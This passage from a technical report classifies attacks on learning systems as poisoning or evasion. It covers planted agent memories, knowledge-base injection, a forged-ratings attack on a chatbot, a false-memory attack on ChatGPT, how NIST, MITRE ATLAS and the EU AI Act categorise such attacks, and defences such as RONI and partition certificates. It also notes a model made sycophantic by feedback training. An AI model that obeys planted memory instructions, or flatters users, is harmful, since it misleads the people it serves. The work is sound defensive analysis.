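Some of the malicious texts were plain commands, such as an instruction to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor verification. Others contained no command. One document said that staff routinely re-enter their credentials at a certain web address to stay on the WiFi, and an agent might save this as a useful fact about the network. The document gives the model no instruction to obey, so it hardly counts as prompt injection. It is closer to clean-label poisoning, because the attacker supplies only the text and leaves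 the agent to interpret it.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

Companies have already tried to plant promotional messages in the memory of the public's AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that were meant to do this. Many were behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opened an assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

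This is good evidence of attempts but little evidence of how many succeeded. Microsoft reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer occurred when its researchers tried to reproduce them. All 31 were real businesses rather than criminals. Ready-made software for creating such buttons is freely available.

In a test described in Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data*, the researcher Johann Rehberger used indirect prompt injection to make ChatGPT store false memories that a user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and believed the Earth was flat. ChatGPT then used these memories in later conversations. The test showed that the attack was possible at the time, not that it had harmed anyone.

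### When ratings become training data

Conversations can also affect a model's weights if the operator later trains on them. Many chatbots let people mark an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and developers use these ratings to train the model toward answers people like. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user could exploit these ratings to teach a model something false.

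The attacker can choose the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the answer. Hilel and colleagues got around this by telling the model to flip a coin and give either a true statement or a false one, then giving a thumbs up whenever the false one appeared. The coin matters because a model already certain to give the false statement would learn nothing from the rating, just as the weighted-sum spam filter barely changes when a label matches what it already predicted.

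They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them from the attacker, then asked it ordinary multiple-choice questions about an imaginary animal. The model preferred the false answer 5% of the time before this training and 51% afterwards. When the attacker's prompts also included a question like those in the test, the figure rose to 65%. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 60%, so an operator who looked only at that score would not have noticed the attack.

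In another experiment, the attacker spread false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 in one day. With 1,000 malicious ratings, the model preferred the false version 85% of the time when training included 2,000 ordinary ratings, and 73% when it included 10,000. Without any malicious ratings, the figures were about 27% and 32%. The ordinary ratings were unlikely to correct the false news because they concerned unrelated topics and came from a dataset the model had already trained on. A large service would collect far more than 10,000 ratings and could limit how many it accepts from each person. The study shows that ratings can teach a model false information, but it doesn't establish that one person could do this to a major chatbot.

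This is poisoning under any of the definitions in use, and it involves no evasion. The model does what the prompt asked when it reads out the false statement, and the harm comes when other people use the retrained model. Gmail spammers used the same method when they marked their own mail as "not spam".

User ratings can change a deployed model even when no one is attacking it. Hilel and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that training on user feedback had unexpectedly made one of its models sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree.

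### The case for evasion and the case for poisoning

Attacks on retrieval stores and agent memories can reasonably be classified as either poisoning or evasion. The argument for evasion is that the weights never change. A language model is a fixed function of its prompt, and a planted memory is part of that prompt. On this view, the attacker has found an input on which a trained model errs, and it doesn't matter that the software assembled that input from text written at different times. Dong and colleagues come close to this view when they distinguish memory records, which serve only as examples during inference, from training data. They say conventional backdoor attacks don't apply to such records, but they still call the attack "poisoning".

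The argument for classifying these attacks as poisoning is that users deal with the whole system, and the system has changed. The clinician who asks a normal question about patient A gets a wrong answer because of something another person did earlier. Dash and colleagues write that prompt injection requires the instruction to be present each time, whereas memory poisoning needs only one successful write. According to *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, the planted instruction can outlive both the page it came from and the session in which the agent read it. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) notes that when several users or services share a memory, one write can influence many later tasks.

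A case from Alt and colleagues shows how little separates the labels "poisoning" and "evasion". A developer uploads a 20-page datasheet for a mobile game to a gaming forum's database, with a sentence in the middle telling any AI system to recommend the game as exciting and cheap. Some teenagers later use a language model to search the forum, and it recommends the game. Alt and colleagues classify this as indirect prompt injection, and therefore as evasion, although the method is nearly the same as in PoisonedRAG, which is named for poisoning.

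### Drawing the line at persistent state

One way to settle the matter is to ask whether the attack changes anything the system keeps, instead of asking only about parameters. Persistent state is whatever a system keeps outside its parameters from one input to the next. Call it m, and write the system's answer to an input z as f(z, w, m). The earlier test for poisoning compared the parameters w₁ with the w₀ that the system would have had without the attacker. The wider test says that an input poisons the system if, for some later input z,

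f(z, w₁, m₁) is wrong and f(z, w₀, m₀) is right.

For a spam filter that stores nothing outside its weights, this test is the same as the old one. For a frozen language model, w₁ and w₀ are equal, so any difference must come from m. MINJA and PoisonedRAG now count as poisoning, while a hidden instruction that affects only one summary still counts as evasion.

The main benefit of classifying a planted memory as poisoning is that it groups attacks by the clean-up they need. After a pure evasion attack, the operator can block the malicious page and has nothing to repair. After an attack on a memory or a training set, the operator has to find out when the bad material arrived, remove it or return to an earlier version, and check what the system did in the meantime. Calling a planted memory "evasion" could lead a response team to block the page and leave the memory in place.

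Cleaning up a poisoned memory is similar in outline to cleaning up poisoned weights, but much easier. A user of Microsoft 365 Copilot can delete a saved memory in the settings. NIST (2025) describes two ways to remove the influence of particular examples from a model's weights, which researchers developed for people who want their private data removed. The operator can retrain the model from scratch or from an earlier checkpoint, or can adjust the parameters to approximate the same result, which takes less computation but gives weaker guarantees.

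Deleting a memory may not be enough either, if the agent has already built on it. MINJA creates a chain of records in which each helps produce the next, so removing one can leave the others working. Hermes also turns completed tasks into reusable procedures, which it revises as it works. Dash and colleagues warn that Hermes treats any step that ran without an error as validated, so a malicious step could become more entrenched with use. They tested only one later session, so they didn't measure whether this happens.

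The proposal to widen the definition of poisoning has real drawbacks. The word "training" hardly describes an agent saving a note. The theory of poisoning concerns what a learning algorithm will do with bad data, so results such as Kearns and Li's 9.1% threshold do not help predict whether a retriever will select a planted document. A paper that adopted the wider definition would also be hard to compare with the many that define poisoning as an attack on training data.

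The wider test could also be too broad. If someone submits a false change-of-address form and a chatbot later reads out the wrong address, the test counts this as poisoning, though a program with no machine learning would make the same mistake. But the proposal fits how security engineers already use the word "poisoning". Microsoft, for example, compares the "Summarize with AI" buttons to SEO poisoning, which means manipulating search engine results and doesn't require training a model.

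The classification also depends on what counts as one input. If each message counts separately, every jailbreak that takes several messages would be poisoning, because a chatbot keeps the early messages of a conversation while it answers the later ones. Treating the whole conversation as a single input avoids this, and is consistent with the effect ending when the conversation does. It works less well for an agent that stays in one session for days and handles dozens of unrelated tasks.

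The forum datasheet shows a related weakness in the distinction between poisoning and evasion, which is a poor guide to how many people an attack will reach. The attack is poisoning if the chatbot's operator copied the forum into its own store, because the datasheet is then part of m, and evasion if the chatbot searches the live forum, because the operator then keeps nothing. The teenagers get the same recommendation either way. The distinction does show who can fix the problem, since the operator can delete a document from its own store but has to ask the forum to remove one from the live site.

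Persistent state seems more useful as a second question than as a replacement for the first. "Poisoning" alone can keep its established meaning, which involves learning, and the widely used terms "memory poisoning" and "retrieval poisoning" can indicate that the attacker changed something else. An incident report would still need to name each place the attacker's text reached, because text can move between them. Suppose a planted memory leads an assistant to recommend a company, the user gives the answer a thumbs up, and the operator trains the next model on that rating. Deleting the memory would fix that user's assistant but would not undo whatever the new model had learned.

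## How current standards and laws draw the line

An operator who has to report an attack on a model that keeps learning will probably want to use published categories. NIST, the US standards institute, and MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, each maintain a set. In the European Union, the AI Act lists several kinds of attack that developers of high-risk AI systems will have to guard against. None of these texts was written mainly for models that keep learning, and some fit such models better than others.

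### NIST's five dimensions

NIST AI 100-2, the terminology report by Vassilev and colleagues, is voluntary guidance with no legal force. In March 2025, NIST announced plans to update it every year, but in November 2026 NIST's website still listed the March 2025 edition as final and showed no successor.

The report classifies attacks along five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The type is either predictive AI, such as a spam filter, or generative AI, such as a chatbot. The goals and levels of knowledge closely follow the older research taxonomies. For predictive AI, the report lists six capabilities an attacker might have, which the table illustrates with examples involving spam.

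| Capability | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Inserting or modifying training examples | Getting messages into the filter's training set |
| Model control | Changing the parameters, or sending malicious updates in federated learning | Sending false updates to a filter that many phones train together |
| Testing data control | Altering inputs to a deployed model | Padding a sales pitch with business words |
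| Label limit | Having no control over the labels of training examples | Sending mail that the recipient will label |
| Source code control | Changing the learning software or a library it uses | Tampering with an open-source training library |
| Query access | Sending inputs and seeing the answers | Sending test messages to one's own account |

"Label limit" is an odd entry because it describes something the attacker cannot do. More importantly, the list separates control of training data from control of testing data, although a spammer can gain both by sending one message if the filter trains on incoming mail. An analyst therefore has to know how the filter is updated before deciding which capabilities a spammer has.

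### What "already trained" leaves out

The report's glossary defines poisoning as interference with a model during its training stage. The main text describes the deployment stage as one in which "the ML model is already trained" and the attacker could mount evasion or privacy attacks. Read literally, this means that mail sent to a spam filter after its release cannot poison it.

The glossary allows a more sensible reading, in which the two stages can overlap. It defines the training stage as the one in which a model learns parameters from training data, and the deployment stage as the one in which the model is in live use. Neither definition requires training to end before deployment begins, so a filter that learns while it sorts mail is in both stages at once.

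Vassilev and colleagues seem to have had something like this in mind. In their example of industrial detectors that operators retrain on data from a running plant, the attacker imitates corrupted sensors "at training time", although the detector is already in use. They also discuss Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal as cases in which attackers made poisoned samples after a model's release and counted on it being updated. That discussion is the only place where their report mentions online learning by name. Its glossary has no entry for online learning, continual learning or test-time adaptation.

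The stage rule therefore covers periodic retraining and online learning only in its examples, not in its definitions. This is strange, because poisoning a model that keeps updating may be the most common form of poisoning outside the laboratory. The report's only real-world cases of poisoning are Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal, and it describes all three as systems that kept updating. None of the three is a case of attackers poisoning a model before its first release, though the public evidence is thin for Tay and incomplete for VirusTotal.

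It also casts doubt on a general claim in the report by Vassilev and colleagues, that poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world because it requires control over the training process. The claim fairly describes an attack on a company's private dataset. But if a filter trains on whatever arrives, an outsider can gain some control by sending email, and the difficulty is sending enough of it.

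Classifying attacks by the attacker's capability works better than classifying them by the stage at which they occur. NIST's diagram of attacks on predictive AI connects data poisoning to training data control, so a message that enters the training set fits that class whether or not the model is already in use. NIST gives each class an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.013 for data poisoning, and an incident report could cite both.

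Attacks on test-time adaptation are harder to categorize as evasion or poisoning. In the attack by Wu and colleagues, malicious images change how a model classifies other people's images in the same batch. The main text of NIST's report describes evasion as altering a sample so that the model misclassifies it, but here the victims' images are unaltered. Poisoning doesn't fit well either. Methods like Tent adjust parameters to lower a loss, but they use the images being classified instead of training data. Other methods only recompute means and variances, so they have no loss to lower.

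The glossary defines "adversarial example" slightly more broadly than the main text does, as a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehaviour at deployment time. It does not specify that the model must misclassify that same sample. Under this definition, the malicious images could count as evasion, but the broader wording is probably accidental.

### Are backdoors the only attacks that need both kinds of data?

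The attack on Polygraph appears to be an exception to the claim by Vassilev and colleagues that only backdoors require control of both training and testing data. Spam sent to a target that retrains only on its filter's mistakes appears to be another. The spammer needs to control both kinds of data, even though the same email serves as the input to the deployed model and as the training example.

Some backdoors need only one kind of access, so reading "both" as two separate kinds doesn't fully defend the claim. The spammer has only one kind, the ability to send mail, and the operator's own routine turns the mail into training data. But one kind is also enough in the attack by Nguyen and Nguyen on models that adapt during use, because the malicious images and the image with the trigger arrive in the same batch.

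Other parts of NIST's report describe backdoors that require no control of training data. An attacker can plant one by changing the source code when a customer outsources training, or by modifying the structure of the model. In federated learning, a participant can plant one by sending the server malicious updates. Vassilev and colleagues note that most backdoors planted this way fade unless the compromised participants keep taking part in training, although a backdoor lasts longer if the attacker puts it in parameters the model rarely uses.

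The claim is accurate for the classic backdoor, which an attacker plants in a dataset before training. A safer general rule is that a backdoor needs both a change to the model and a later input containing the trigger. This rule doesn't specify how the attacker changes the model or who supplies the trigger.

### A separate scheme for generative AI

For generative AI, NIST's report keeps the division between training and deployment but changes the categories. Its three main groups are poisoning, direct prompting attacks by the system's primary user, and indirect prompt injection by a third party. It adds misuse to the attacker's possible goals, which means getting around a developer's restrictions on what a model may produce. The attacker's capabilities are training data control, query access, model control and resource control. Resource control means control over documents or web pages that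 the model reads while in use.

The generative scheme has no category for evasion. This makes little difference for a chatbot, but Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that people also use generative models for predictive tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text. If a padded email fools a spam filter built on a language model, the attack could count as evasion under the predictive scheme or prompt injection under the generative one, and the right choice isn't obvious.

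The report is clearer about human feedback. It warns that poisoning can affect the stage of training that uses people's preferences, because developers may deliberately collect this data from many participants. The false ratings that Hilel and colleagues tested would therefore count as data poisoning, even though users submit such ratings while talking to a deployed model.

The term "poisoning" is also confusing when an attacker adds text to a document store. In its report, NIST calls attacks such as PoisonedRAG "knowledge base poisoning" but classifies them as indirect prompt injection, a deployment-time attack. They do not meet the glossary's definition of poisoning, because no training takes place. Yet the glossary entry for retrieval-augmented generation describes it as allowing a model's "internal knowledge" to change without retraining, which comes close to implying that an attacker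 can change a system without changing its parameters.

The report mentions memory only as an additional feature of some agents. A planted memory would probably count as indirect prompt injection, by analogy with a planted document, but that category fits poorly when the attacker is another user. In the MINJA attack, the attacker controls no external document and only asks questions, as in a direct prompting attack, but someone else later gets the wrong answer, as in an indirect one.

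### MITRE ATLAS: one attack, several techniques

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems now in version 2026.07, avoids much of this trouble because it doesn't sort by stage. Its 16 tactics are the attacker's goals at each step, such as gaining initial access or stealing data, and each tactic has a list of techniques for achieving it. An attack normally uses several techniques, so an analyst can record the same email as both evasion and poisoning without contradiction.

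The tactics don't follow the usual distinction between poisoning and evasion. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, including both poisoning the target model and crafting adversarial data to feed it. "Persistence" includes leaving poisoned training data behind to keep a foothold. "Defense Evasion" means avoiding detection by security software that uses AI. Fooling a malware detector clearly belongs there, but fooling a car's sign reader, which most research papers would also call evasion, doesn't involve avoiding detection. An older copy of the catalogue, hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, does include a general technique for evading a model, described as possible through ordinary access to a deployed model.

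Some technique definitions suit an updating model better than others. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* describes attackers who modify data or labels, either by compromising the supply chain or after gaining access to the system. A stranger whose email ends up in a training set has not obviously done either. The definition also assumes a backdoor, since it describes a weakness that is later activated by inputs containing a trigger. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes had no trigger and harmed ordinary mail. MITRE seems to apply the definition more broadly in practice, since its account of Tay describes users skewing the bot's dataset just by talking to it.

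MITRE's *Poison AI Model* fits better. It covers any manipulation of a model's weights that changes its behaviour, including training on poisoned data and further fine-tuning, whether the damage is general or limited to particular topics. This is close to a test of whether the learned function has changed. It would include a padded email once the filter had trained on it, and arguably a malicious batch that changed the parameters Tent carries over. Applying it to a method that only recomputes means and variances would be a stretch, because the weights don't change.

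MITRE's ATLAS includes a technique for language models that act as agents, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, which NIST's report lacks. It covers attempts to change an agent's behaviour persistently through the text the agent works from. The attacker can add instructions to the agent's memory or send messages in a conversation that the model will reread. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, worked with MITRE on this and related additions, 14 techniques and subtechniques in all. Zenity describes the memory attack as persisting "changes to the LLM", which is misleading because the language model doesn't change.

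Context poisoning includes attacks on conversations, so a jailbreak that takes five messages could count, even though its effect disappears when the chat ends. Someone cleaning up after an attack therefore learns more from knowing whether it poisoned memory or a conversation than from the label "context poisoning."

### Attacks and feedback loops in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life cycle. It deals with attacks and continued learning in separate paragraphs (European Commission, *Article 15*).

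Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires measures against AI-specific attacks "where appropriate". It lists data poisoning (manipulation of the training data set), model poisoning (manipulation of pre-trained components used in training), adversarial examples or "model evasion" (inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake), attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws.

Paragraph 4, on robustness, covers systems that "continue to learn" after release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must deal with any feedback loops of this kind. The Commission's short, non-binding summary of the article mentions poisoning and adversarial examples but leaves out this requirement.

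Suppose a company uses a recruitment tool that retrains on the careers of the people it hires. If the tool wrongly rejects graduates of one college, the company never collects the records that would correct the mistake, which creates a feedback loop without an attacker. Suppose instead that an applicant hides keywords in a CV to get a high ranking. The CV is an adversarial example, and if the company later trains the tool to treat it as a good candidate's CV, the tool may also misrank other applicants.

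If the label came from the tool's own ranking, the second case also involves a feedback loop, because a wrong output has become training data.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, treats feedback loops as a cause of distribution shift and classes them under non-adversarial robustness, along with changes such as a hospital buying a new X-ray machine. This classification matches the article's structure, but an attacker can also use a feedback loop. The two-weight spam filter learned to accept a sales pitch because it treated its own mistakes as correct labels.

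Paragraph 5 describes data poisoning as attacks "trying to manipulate the training data set". This wording depends on which data the attacker targets, so it covers attacks both before and after release. That suits models that keep learning better than NIST's stage rule does. The weak point is the word "trying", because a spammer who only wants one message delivered can corrupt the filter by accident, without trying to manipulate its training data.

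This gap probably matters little in law, because the list of attacks is not exhaustive and the same paragraph generally requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It is less clear how "unauthorised third parties" applies to registered users. For example, the Gmail spammers who marked their own mail as "not spam" were allowed to use that button, but not to sabotage the filter with it.

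"Model poisoning" also has a different meaning in each text. In NIST's report, it includes malicious updates that participants send during federated learning. The AI Act's description covers pre-trained components, and an update from a participant's phone isn't one in the ordinary sense. MITRE's similarly named technique includes training on poisoned data, which is data poisoning in the other two texts.

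Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit, education and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the same dates and lists 2 August 2026 as the original date for the first group. An ordinary spam filter doesn't appear to belong to either group.

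Lawmakers delayed the dates partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. The new dates will not move if the standards are late again. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Because the rule refers to design, a system that only keeps learning as its developer intended would probably remain outside the Act, even if its parameters changed a great deal.

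### Five cases under three schemes

The table applies the definitions as written and gives the nearest category where none really fits. The malicious batch is the kind Wu and colleagues used, and the planted memory is one that later misleads another user. The backdoor case is the input that carries the trigger, after somebody has tampered with the model.

| Case | NIST AI 100-2 | MITRE ATLAS | AI Act, Article 15 |
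|---|---|---|---|
| Altered input to a frozen model | Evasion | Model evasion | Adversarial example |
| The same input, after the model retrains on it | Evasion, then data poisoning; covered by examples but not by the definitions | Model evasion, then Poison AI Model | Adversarial example; also data poisoning if the attacker was trying to manipulate the training data |
| Malicious test-time batch | Silent; the glossary's wording might allow evasion | Poison AI Model if the weights change; otherwise unclear | Adversarial example, since the input need not be the one the model gets wrong |
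| Planted agent memory | Silent on memory; nearest category is indirect prompt injection | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Silent on memory; nearest category is adversarial example |
| Backdoor trigger | Part of backdoor poisoning | Insert Backdoor Trigger, a separate technique from the poisoning | Silent on triggers; the input fits "adversarial example", and the earlier tampering may be data or model poisoning |

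## What the classification changes for defenders

Classifying an attack mainly helps an operator decide what to fix. Evasion calls for a model that makes fewer mistakes on altered inputs, while poisoning calls for keeping bad data from changing the model. The tests differ too. To measure vulnerability to evasion, a tester alters inputs and counts the model's errors on them. To measure the effect of poisoning, a tester trains the model with and without the suspect data and compares errors on unaltered inputs, adding only the trigger if the attack is a backdoor. A filter that sent all mail to the spam folder would make no errors on altered spam in the first test, but would misclassify every legitimate message in the second.

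### Making a fixed model harder to fool

Adversarial training, which teaches a model the correct labels of adversarial examples, puts the attacker's search inside the defender's:

min over w of Σ max over x′ of ℓ(y, x′, w)

The inner problem is the evasion problem, with the usual limit on how far x′ can be from the original input. NIST counts adversarial training among three approaches that have proved resilient, but it makes training take much more computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. It also prepares a model mainly for the kind of alteration used in training. For example, a phishing detector trained against tiny pixel changes may still fail when someone crops the page.

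A low error rate on altered inputs may mean only that the tester's attack was weak. NIST cites a study in which researchers got around 13 published defences by designing attacks specifically for them.

Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by giving a guarantee. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. With two classes and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, no alteration shorter than

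σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Here p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The two-weight spam filter gives the spammer's unpadded pitch, (1, 0.9), a score of 1.1. With σ = 0.5, it flags about 84% of noisy copies, and the guaranteed distance is 0.49. The spammer's padding moved the message by 1.2, so the guarantee never covered it.

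The guarantee also applies to only one set of weights. After the filter trains on one padded copy, the guaranteed distance falls to 0.18, and after two copies to 0.05. After three, the filter lets the unaltered pitch through. An operator who certifies a model in January and lets it learn until June has no guarantee for the June model unless they repeat the calculation. Formal verification, the third approach on NIST's list, has the same limitation because it proves facts about a particular network. It is also hard to scale to large networks. Robustness from adversarial training may also fade if later updates use only ordinary examples.

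### Limiting what bad data can do

Some defences against poisoning filter the data before training. Robust training instead keeps the data but reduces the influence of unusual examples. The backbone network detector was easy to poison because it relied on variance, which a few extreme values can dominate. Suppose the traffic on a link over five periods is 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 units, with a variance of 2. If an attacker's junk traffic turns the 12 into 100, the variance rises to about 1,311. Huang and colleagues built a version called Antidote that uses the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median), which is 1 in both cases. An attacker who could alter most of the periods would still move the median.

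A dictionary attack raises the spam scores of nearly all mail, so Nelson and colleagues tried using half of the training data to choose new thresholds for "spam" and "unsure" in the SpamBayes filter. The filter stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training set.

Partition-based methods provide a certificate against poisoning. The defender divides the training messages into, say, 50 non-overlapping parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the message itself. A separate filter learns from each part, and the 50 filters vote. Each poisoned message is in only one part, so it can corrupt at most one vote. If 35 filters classify an email as legitimate and 15 classify it as spam, the attacker must corrupt ten votes to force a tie, so nine poisoned messages can't change the verdict. The drawback is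 that each filter learns from only a fiftieth of the data.

This certificate guarantees only that the verdict would have been the same without the poison. The verdict may still be wrong, and the certificate doesn't cover alterations to the email itself. If the filters keep learning, the limit of nine applies to all the poisoned messages in their accumulated training data, so a spammer who gets two in each week exceeds it in five weeks. The problem is more serious if the joint vote also labels incoming mail for the next training run. One corrupted vote can then change a close decision, and the wrong label may go into a part of the data that the attacker never touched. One poisoned message can therefore affect several filters, so the guarantee no longer holds.

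### Reject On Negative Impact

Nelson and colleagues also proposed a data filter called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. (NIST's report expands the name as "Region of Non-Interest", which appears to be a mistake.) It tests each message for poisoning before the spam filter trains on it:

1. Draw a small training set and a separate quiz set, both with known labels, from the filter's initial pool of mail.
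2. Train one filter on the training set and another on the same set plus the candidate message.
3. Compare the two filters' errors on the quiz set.
4. Repeat with other random samples and average the differences.
5. Discard the candidate if it causes substantially more errors.

In the original experiment, the training set held 20 messages and the quiz set 50, and the researchers repeated the comparison five times. The small training set makes the harm easier to see, because one dictionary email is nearly 5% of 21 messages but would have little visible effect among 10,000. The quiz set contained about 25 legitimate messages, and each dictionary email reduced the number the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between the two figures caught every attack email without rejecting any of 120 ordinary spam messages.

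Huang and colleagues summarise a larger test in which RONI again rejected every dictionary email. They also report how the defence affects a filter trained on 1,000 ordinary messages when there is no attack.

| Training data | Legitimate mail classified correctly | Spam classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 messages | 98% | 80% |
| Messages left after RONI | 95% | 87% |

The defence lost three percentage points on legitimate mail because RONI threw out about 3% of the ordinary messages. The improvement on spam was unexpected, and the researchers suspected that some innocent emails resemble attack emails closely enough to confuse the filter. Under attack, the benefit was much larger than the loss. When emails built from the Usenet word list made up 1% of the training set, an undefended filter classified only 47% of legitimate mail correctly, compared with 95% for a filter protected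 by RONI.

RONI did badly against the focused attack, which tries to block one expected email. It removed only 7% of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed 10% of the target email's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. Nelson and colleagues explain that the damage falls on a future email, so it may not show up on the mail available for testing. An unoptimised version of RONI also made training take about a hundred times longer.

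### Why testing one message at a time misses a gradual attack

Suppose the operator of the two-weight filter uses RONI with a quiz set that includes the spammer's original pitch, which is the best case for the defence. Training on one padded copy lowers the pitch's score from 1.10 to 0.41. The score is still above zero, so the filter makes no new error and RONI accepts the copy. RONI also accepts the other two copies because they are identical to the first. The filter then trains on all three and lets the pitch through.

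Testing each copy against the latest version of the filter would help a little. The third copy would fail, but the first two would stay in the training data and leave the pitch with a score of only 0.12. The spammer could then get the pitch through by raising the business vocabulary from 0.9 to 1.0, compared with more than 2.0 against the original filter.

The operator could catch this attack by testing the copies as a group, or by looking at changes in scores as well as verdicts. Comparing each new filter with one from several months ago would also help. In the Boiling Frog attack, each week's detector differs only slightly from the last, so a comparison with the previous week would find little even as the total change became large. But legitimate mail also changes over several months, so a large difference is a reason to investigate rather than proof of an attack.

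### Defences tested on models that learn online

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, compared defences against two kinds of attacker. The semi-online attacker, as in Wang and Chaudhuri's earlier study, knows the whole stream and cares only about the final model, which in this study it wants to match a chosen target. The fully online attacker is more realistic than in the earlier study because it sees only past data and can insert examples only at positions fixed in advance.

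All four defences discard examples that break a rule. The table shows how they fared against the semi-online attacker.

| Defence | Examples it accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit | Those whose list of features, treated as a vector, is short enough | The attacker can always approach the target quickly |
| Trusted labels | The same, but an annotator supplies the label | Ranges from quick success to impossible, depending on the target |
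| Distance to class average | Those close to the average of their own class | Depends on how strict the limit is |
| Slab | Those close to their class average along the line joining the two averages | Often impossible, even with a limit loose enough to keep 70–80% of clean examples |

"Quickly" here means that the number of poisoned examples grows with the logarithm of the accuracy the attacker wants, so getting ten times closer to the target takes the same number of extra examples each time. Trusted labels can stop the attack if no correctly labelled example would push the model towards the target. This result is theoretical because the researchers lacked suitable labelling functions for an experiment.

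Attacks that succeeded against the final model did not always succeed throughout the stream. Wang and colleagues describe a problem in which a single feature determines the label. An attacker who adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples, because each clean example is enough to teach the model the whole rule. Another problem has 10,000 features, and each clean example concerns only one of them. There, the same attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

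Experiments with linear classifiers showed a similar pattern. When a tenth of the stream was poisoned, the attack harmed a film-review classifier most and a simple medical classifier least. Slab was the most effective defence overall. The error rate was usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of clean examples, since a stricter filter discarded too much of what the model needed to learn. The filters based on class averages calculated them from clean data that the attacker could not alter. An operator who recalculated those averages from incoming data would let the attacker shift them.

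More recent work has looked for guarantees. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, point out that earlier certificates covered attackers who poison a dataset once, before training. Their certificate covers one who watches the model and adapts. They choose a function h that assigns a number to each possible state of the model. In the long run, the rises and falls of h average out to zero, so the attacker's average gain can't exceed the largest possible value of

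(gain in the current state) + (expected change in h at the next step).

For example, suppose a model tracks the average of its inputs. Honest inputs average 0, and the model's estimate θ moves a fraction η of the way towards each new input. The attacker supplies a share ν of the inputs, none above 1, and wants θ to be high. With h = θ/η, the expected change in h is at most ν − θ. Adding the attacker's gain, θ, gives at most ν, so an attacker with 5% of the inputs can't keep the average estimate above 0.05, however they time the attack. This limit is tighter than the centroid detector's because the attacker's inputs must stay near the true average instead of the current estimate.

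Bose and colleagues worked out certificates only for averages and linear classifiers. They tested the classifiers with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, and none of the attacks they tried exceeded the certified limit on damage. But they assume that honest data always come from the same distribution, so the guarantee doesn't cover a model that has to adapt to real changes in the data.

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) studies models that train on one batch of data after another, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous parameters. If an attacker keeps poisoning a constant share of the batches and can shift the data in a consistent direction, no choice of penalty guarantees that the model will learn correctly. The poisoned batches can look exactly like genuine changes in the data, so any penalty strong enough to block them may block genuine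 changes too.

A defence is possible if the attacker poisons only a fixed number of batches, however badly. Hu and Duan calculate a score from the last two updates that removes the influence of earlier ones. A jump in the score doesn't identify which of the two batches was bad, so the system discards both updates. In tests on two image datasets, this detected all ten poisoned batches among 100. On one dataset, accuracy stayed "deceptively stable" during the attack, so an operator who watched only accuracy could have missed it. The practical version compares each score with a recent average, which an attacker might be able to raise slowly. The theoretical guarantee avoids that weakness but covers only a linear model whose correct parameters never change.

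### Controls on the update path

An operator can also interrupt the steps by which an input changes the model. The table matches each control to the step it breaks.

| Control | Step it breaks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before training | Storage: the operator can delete inputs before the model learns from them | Inputs that look normal on inspection, such as early Boiling Frog traffic |
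| A cap on each source's share | Selection: extra inputs from one source stay out of the training set | An attacker with many accounts |
| Trusted labels | Labelling: neither the attacker nor the model's own mistakes decide the label | Inputs that do harm under a correct label, such as dictionary emails |
| A fixed test set before each update | Update: the operator doesn't deploy a model that does worse | Damage to inputs unlike those in the test set |
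| Rollback | Update, after deployment: the operator restores earlier parameters | Poison that was already in the restored version |

A cap on the number of messages works better if it also limits each message's influence. The Usenet attack needed only 101 emails because each contained 90,000 words. If the filter learned from at most 1,000 words per message, the attacker would need 90 emails to cover the list once and 9,090 to cover it 101 times. With a further cap of five messages per sender, sending those 9,090 emails would take 1,818 senders.

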